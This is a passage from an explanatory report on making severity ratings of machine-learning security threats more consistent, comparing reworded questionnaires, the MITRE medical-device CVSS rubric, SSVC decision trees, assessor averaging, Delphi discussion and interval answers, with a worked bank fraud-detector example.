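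For security flaws, Feng and colleagues changed the reports instead of the scale, rearranging all four to separate what the author claimed from what the author had demonstrated. Claude Opus 5.5's score for the e-mail flaw fell from 6.1 to 4.2, and its scores for two others fell from 9.1 to 7.5 and from 9.8 to 7.8. Four reports are too few to estimate a typical effect, but the last two flaws moved to a lower severity band, and the e-mail flaw came within 0.3 points of one.

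### Questions that a model rewords

FRAME leaves the severity ratings to people and uses a model only to reword the questions for each system. The rewording could make people's answers more consistent, because employees have less to imagine when the questions describe their own product. It could also make answers from different organisations harder to compare.

In an invented example, a bank and a hospital each adapt the general question about an attacker who copies their model. The bank's version mentions criminals who use the copy to rehearse fraudulent payments, and the hospital's mentions a competitor who sells the copy. Both answer "High", but the bank has rated an aid to fraud and the hospital a loss of income. An insurer or regulator that counted the two answers together would be combining ratings of different harms. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*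 (2026) treats a fully reworded prompt for a model as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test, and the same reasoning applies to a reworded questionnaire for people.

This loss matters more for the severity answers, and for an organisation that repeats the exercise, than for FRAME's final scores, which are unsuitable for comparing systems anyway. If the model rewords the questions again the following year, an owner's new answer may reflect the new wording rather than a change of mind. Keeping the first year's wording would avoid this.

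*FRAME* does not report measuring whether rewording the questions improves agreement or how much it reduces comparability, and the experiments with scales and prompts mostly concern models' answers, not those of system owners. To test agreement, researchers could give some of a system's developers the general questions and others the customised ones, then compare the ICC in the two groups. To test comparability, they could describe one system to a group of assessors and give half of them the bank's wording and half the hospital's, so that any systematic difference between the halves would come from the wording.

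## What makes ratings more consistent, and what does it cost?

Averaging the ratings of several independent assessors has the most predictable effect, because a formula gives the number of assessors a team needs. More precise questions remove some causes of disagreement, but someone has to write them and make the judgements they contain. The evidence for decision trees, structured discussion and interval answers comes from small trials, and most of it is not about the severity of machine-learning threats.

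### A fraud question with fewer gaps

The bank's questionnaire asked how severe the impact would be if an attacker fooled the fraud detector. A more precise version could read:

> An attacker learns to craft card payments that the fraud detector accepts as genuine, and nobody notices for 12 months. The $500 cap on each payment and the refund policy stay in force. How much would the bank itself lose in those 12 months, including refunds to customers? How many payments a week did you assume?

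| Level | Loss to the bank over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Very Low | Under $10,000 |
| Low | $10,000 to under $100,000 |
| Medium | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| High | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Very High | $10 million or more |

An assessor can no longer use the customer's refund as a reason to answer "Low". At 40 payments a week the loss is $1,040,000, which is "High". Assessors can still disagree, because 38 payments a week would cost $988,000 ("Medium") and 39 would cost $1,014,000 ("High"). But because they have written down their assumptions, they can see that their estimates differ by one payment a week.

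Whoever writes the question makes some of the judgements that assessors would otherwise make. If the bank's staff would in fact notice the fraud after a month, the loss would be about $87,000, or "Low", and everyone who followed the instructions would rate it two levels too high. The writer also has to word the question separately for each threat, which takes time and knowledge of the system.

Dollar bands do not suit every harm. A team can add parallel bands for injuries or leaked records, but must then decide which harms are equally bad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used such a scale to survey 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion. One casualty therefore corresponds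 to about $1 million at the top of the "substantial" band, while one death corresponds to $100,000 at the bottom of the "catastrophic" band.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the descriptions of a level may not be equivalent across types of harm. Two experts can therefore choose the same level for the same risk while picturing harms they would not consider equally bad. Saeri and colleagues also note that small changes to the descriptions could move a risk across the 10% threshold they use to compare chances of catastrophe.

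### Decision rules for medical devices

A decision rule specifies which answer an assessor should give for a given set of facts. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019) provides such rules for CVSS 3.0. Coley and Chase wrote it at MITRE, a US research organisation, under contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

The rubric replaces each CVSS question with a series of smaller ones. For Attack Vector, the analyst first asks whether the attacker can use any network or communication protocol. If so, the analyst asks whether the network uses internet protocols. If it does, the answer is "Network". If not, the analyst asks whether the connection is wireless, and then whether its range is about 10 feet or less. The answer is "Local" for a short-range wireless connection and "Adjacent" for a longer-range one.

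When the analyst does not know a fact, the rubric uses the answer that gives the highest score. Two people who know nothing about the radio's range will therefore agree on "Adjacent". Coley and Chase chose this rule to be cautious, but it means agreement can come from shared ignorance, and a poorly informed team tends to report higher scores. The analyst records every answer, including the unknowns, so a reviewer can find these cases.

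The evidence on consistency comes from FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision*, which describes pilots with four manufacturers. As a baseline, MITRE compared the CVSS answers that two US government sources, the NVD and ICS-CERT, had published for the same medical-device flaws. ICS-CERT was a team that handled flaws in industrial control systems.

About 37% of the sets of answers were identical, about 26% differed in one answer, and about 40% differed in two or more. (The rounded figures add up to more than 100%.) The sources agreed least about impact, with 66% agreement on confidentiality, 72% on integrity and 74% on availability, compared with 95% on User Interaction. Wunder and colleagues did not report agreement on impact, and these figures help fill that gap.

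In the second pilot, manufacturers divided their staff into two teams that scored the same flaw separately with the rubric. The teams' scores for three flaws were 5.0 and 5.8, 8.2 and 8.0, and 7.5 and 8.3. Each pair fell in the same severity band, and the FDA's summary counts one differing answer per pair. (For the third flaw it prints identical answers for both teams, but the scores fit a disagreement over Scope.)

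Three comparisons are weak evidence that the rubric helped. If about 63% of pairs scored without a rubric differ in at most one answer, as in the baseline, all three pairs would do so about a quarter of the time (0.63³ = 0.25). The two teams also worked for the same manufacturer and knew the same product, unlike the two government sources. A fairer test would have had other teams at the same companies score the flaws without the rubric.

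Participants found the rubric more complex than CVSS alone, but felt that it made their discussions more systematic and helped them agree sooner. When manufacturers rescored six flaws with it, three moved to a different band. One rose from 5.3 to 8.0 because the original team had focused on the claims of the researcher who found it and overlooked other effects on the device's data. A team that adopts new rules therefore has to rescore its existing list or accept that old and new scores are not comparable.

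The FDA approved the rubric for assessing newly disclosed flaws in devices already on sale, although it called the data "relatively 'thin'". The agency expects ratings to still vary somewhat because each party weighs losses differently. The rubric can help a manufacturer and a hospital agree on what an attacker could do to an insulin pump, but they may still disagree about how bad that would be.

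### Decision trees and SSVC

SSVC, one of the four systems that Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared, does not use a score. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* to avoid some problems with CVSS. The analyst answers a few questions in order, and each answer selects a branch of a tree. The last branch ends in an action, such as repairing the flaw at the next scheduled update or immediately. Software suppliers and the organisations that deploy the software use different trees.

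A decision tree does not multiply levels, so its result does not depend on whether "High" counts as 4 or 8. But somebody has to choose the action at the end of each branch, just as with the cells of a risk matrix. Organisations can also draw their own trees. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began developing its own in 2020, according to its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. A customised tree may suit an organisation better, but its results are harder to compare with those of other organisations.

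The designers tested agreement before releasing the first version. According to CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts each assessed nine flaws, once as a supplier and once as a deployer. They all received the same information and wrote down the evidence for every answer. They then met to discuss their differences and could change their answers. The researchers calculated agreement after this meeting.

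| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Largest disagreement on one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whether attackers already exploit the flaw | 0.807 | 1 of 2 steps |
| Technical impact | 0.679 | 1 of 1 |
| Exposure of the system | 0.480 | 1 of 2 |
| Value of the supplier's portfolio | 0.257 | 1 of 1 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.146 | 2 of 4 |
| Impact on safety | 0.122 | 2 of 4 |
| Final action for the supplier | 0.226 | 1 of 3 |
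| Final action for the deployer | 0.295 | 2 of 3 |

The analysts agreed well about whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, which they could mostly find on the information sheet. They agreed least about harm to people and to the organisation. Part of this gap arises because the two harm questions had five possible answers and Fleiss' kappa counts neighbouring answers as complete disagreement. But agreement was also low on the final action, which is the result an organisation would use.

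Five of the six analysts had written the draft, so analysts who had not worked on it might agree even less. The sixth analyst revealed two places where the authors had relied on an understanding they had never written down. CERT/CC found that analysts brought very different background assumptions to the questions about safety and mission, and it added advice on what information to gather. It also removed the portfolio question. It made about ten changes in total but did not repeat the test, so their effect on agreement is unknown.

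### How many assessors does a team need?

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of one rating:

Average-rating ICC = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the ICC for one assessor and k is the number of assessors. To find the number needed for a target T, a team can rearrange the formula:

k = T × (1 − r) ÷ [r × (1 − T)]

For a target of 0.8, this is 4 × (1 − r) ÷ r, rounded up. The table applies this formula to the intervals from the 2018 experiment by Karlzén and colleagues, in which 14 researchers rated threats from descriptions.

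| Rating | ICC for one assessor | Assessors needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, prose, consistency | 0.338–0.663 | 3–8 |
| Severity, prose, absolute agreement | 0.215–0.548 | 4–15 |
| Severity, table, consistency | 0.204–0.518 | 4–16 |
| Severity, table, absolute agreement | 0.149–0.440 | 6–23 |
| Probability, prose, consistency | 0.057–0.281 | 11–67 |

At an ICC of 0.663, two assessors would reach 0.797, just short of the target, so a team would need three. At 0.149, it would need 23. Rating 23 threats would then take 529 ratings instead of 69. A team can narrow this range by measuring its own ICC on a small trial list before it commits people's time.

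Each additional assessor helps less than the one before. The formula predicts that the ICC will rise from 0.338 with one assessor to 0.67 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen, assuming that the added assessors are as reliable as the original ones. A small company may have far fewer than eight people who understand the model.

Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, because ratings that are too high offset ratings that are too low, but it does not reduce an error that everyone shares. If all the bank's employees believe that the $500 cap applies to the attacker's total takings, 23 of them will underrate the fraud as badly as one would. The ICC can be high even when the rating is wrong in this way, because it treats a shared mistake about one threat as a real difference between threats. Inviting someone from another department, who may not share the belief, can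 help more than inviting another close colleague.

Averaging ratings also requires assigning a number to each level, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. The median of an odd number of ratings depends only on the order of the levels, but the Spearman–Brown formula does not give the reliability of a median.

### Discussion between two independent ratings

Assessors who talk before rating can exchange facts, but they may also follow whoever speaks first. A Delphi procedure tries to keep the exchange of facts while limiting the pressure. For severity ratings, it could run as follows:

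1. Each assessor reads the same description, rates the threats alone and writes a reason for each rating.
2. A coordinator shows everyone the ratings and reasons without names.
3. The assessors discuss the threats on which they differ, including how they read the question.
4. Each assessor rates the threats again alone, and may keep the first answer.

The coordinator then combines the second ratings. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) and states that experts need not reach a consensus or change their estimates.

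Saeri and colleagues ran three anonymous rounds with their 272 experts, which shows that the method can work with a large panel. But the method could not fix an unsuitable question. The list of risks included harm to AI systems, but the severity scale had no category for it, and Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the human rights category. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about how the question was framed, not how important they thought the risk was.

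In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a small panel of cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware successfully with help from a language model, given the hardest test task the model could solve. For each of five tasks, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

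The experts' opinions diverged widely. The researchers also excluded two experts, because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. Discussion in IDEA is meant partly to clear up ambiguous wording, but five minutes per task evidently did not reveal these misreadings in time. Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which discussion made answers more accurate, but they could not test accuracy in their own pilot because nobody knows the true probabilities.

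Recruiting experts was difficult too. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of them could not attend and two more left after the first hour. Those who could accept payment received $200. Larger exercises involve far more work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single ransomware scenario. Every estimate needed a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, for a total of 200 numbers per expert, plus written reasons. The process took weeks or months.

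After a discussion, assessors may agree because they have learned new facts or because they have deferred to someone senior, such as the head of security. Written reasons help to tell these cases apart, because an assessor who raises her rating can state which fact changed her mind and a colleague can check it. Hiding names makes it harder to defer to rank, although people in a small company may recognise each other's writing style. Murray and colleagues put participants from the same organisation in different discussion groups, which should also reduce deference.

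A team should calculate its ICC from the first round of ratings. Ratings made after discussion are no longer independent, so using them in the Spearman–Brown formula would overstate how much separate judgement the panel contains. Keeping both rounds lets the team see which threats the raters disagreed on and whether discussion resolved the disagreement.

### Answers that show uncertainty

An assessor who hesitates between "Medium" and "High" has to pick one, and her answer doesn't show her uncertainty. An interval answer lets her mark a range on a continuous scale instead. The midpoint serves as the rating, and the width shows how uncertain she is.

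*Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) describes why UK researchers had experts give ratings by drawing an ellipse across a scale from 0 to 100. In an earlier exercise, experts could choose from only three answers about the difficulty of each step in an attack, which was too coarse for a detailed analysis.

Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk*, analysed such answers from 38 experts at CESG, then the information-security arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The experts rated how hard it would be to attack or evade various components of a government computer system, and rated features such as the maturity of the technology. Experts who were unsure how technically demanding an attack was tended to be unsure of its overall difficulty. Difficulty ratings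 were slightly higher when experts were unsure of a technology's maturity. Single-point answers would not have shown this pattern.

The study concerns difficulty, which is part of feasibility, and not the severity of harm. It also did not test whether intervals increase agreement or match what happens in real attacks. However, intervals describe a disagreement better. If one assessor at the bank marks 20 to 60 and another marks 50 to 90, both could accept a value between 50 and 60. If they mark 20 to 30 and 70 to 80, they either hold different beliefs or have answered different questions.

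People do not always notice that a question is ambiguous, though. *Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020) tested interval answers with 40 participants, mostly from a university. One question asked about a recycling rate of 10% that increases "by 50%", which could mean a rise to 15% or to 60%. The intervals were on average about three times as wide as for a rate that doubles, but the difference was not statistically significant. The answers suggested that many participants had adopted one reading without noticing the other. The two assessors of the fraud detector could likewise give narrow intervals while picturing different victims.

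Participants also understated their uncertainty. When the researchers hid some of the marbles in a display and asked how many were blue, participants widened their intervals by only about four-fifths as much as the missing information justified. Asking people separately for a lowest value, a highest value and their confidence, as IDEA does, may reduce this overconfidence, but it takes longer.

Drawing an interval seems to take modest effort. Participants answered 63 questions in 30 to 40 minutes, including instructions, and rated the format 4.18 out of 5 for ease of use. However, they used a touchscreen and special software, and the bank would still have to decide how to rank threats whose intervals overlap. Widths are also hard to compare near the ends of the scale, because an interval centred on 95 has to be narrow.

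### Estimates in money and frequency

Colleagues can check an estimate of money or frequency. For the bank's figure of $1,040,000, the payments team can check the cap, and the fraud team can compare the 40 payments a week with past cases. If the bank later suffers such an attack, it can compare the actual loss with the estimate, which it could not do with a rating of "High".

Such numbers can still be guesses, because no bank has records of an attack that nobody has tried. A precise figure may also lead readers to think the evidence is better than it is. In Murray and colleagues' study, the experts started from professional forecasters' estimate that the criminals had a 25% chance of succeeding without a language model, then adjusted it using their own judgement.

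Breaking an estimate into parts makes each part easier to check, but the errors can multiply. Murray and colleagues' scenario has six components, from the number of attackers to the damage per attack. If an expert overestimated each one by a factor of two, the estimated yearly loss would be 2⁶ = 64 times too high. Some errors would probably cancel out, though not if the expert is generally pessimistic.

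A team can test its estimators on quantities it can soon look up, such as the number of payments blocked next month. If someone gives ten ranges and says she is 80% confident in each, about eight should contain the true value. Far fewer would be a reason to widen her ranges, though a good result would not prove that she can predict the cost of a stolen model.

### What to report beside a rating

A reader who sees only "High" cannot tell whether five people agreed or one person guessed, but a short record can show this. The entry below is for the rewritten fraud question and uses invented answers.

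| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who rated | Two fraud analysts, a data scientist, a finance officer and a customer-service manager, each alone |
| Spread | Medium, Medium, High, High, High |
| Reasons | The two who answered "Medium" expect 20 payments a week; the others expect 40 |
| Coding | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, from "Very Low" to "Very High" |

The reasons show that the panel disagrees about the number of payments, not the meaning of "High". The fraud team may be able to settle the number from its records. The individual answers behind a CVSS score serve a similar purpose, and the FDA wants manufacturers who use MITRE's rubric to publish them with every score.

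The spread should show how much the assessors' ratings vary, not just how uncertain their average is. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval is for the panel's mean, so with a large panel it can be narrow even if individual experts differ greatly. Averages can also hide differences between risks. Dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave competition a lower chance of catastrophe, 16.6%.

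Finally, the team can test whether small changes in the ratings would alter its ranking. In the next table, each risk score is 10 × likelihood × severity code, and the last two columns show the score if the severity rating moves by one level.

| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Score | One level lower | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of the fraud detector | 0.6 | High | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
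| Theft of the model | 0.8 | Medium | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Poisoning of the training data | 0.3 | Very High | 3.0 | 2.25 | – |
| Membership inference | 0.2 | Low | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Membership inference stays last whichever single rating changes, but first place is much less stable. Theft overtakes evasion if theft's rating rises by one level or evasion's falls by one. The coding also affects first place, since evasion and theft both score 4.8 with the codes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

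A spreadsheet can run these checks in seconds, even for all 11 of FRAME's severity questions. The result matters to the bank because two of its five assessors rated the fraud "Medium", and under that rating, theft of the model would rank first.
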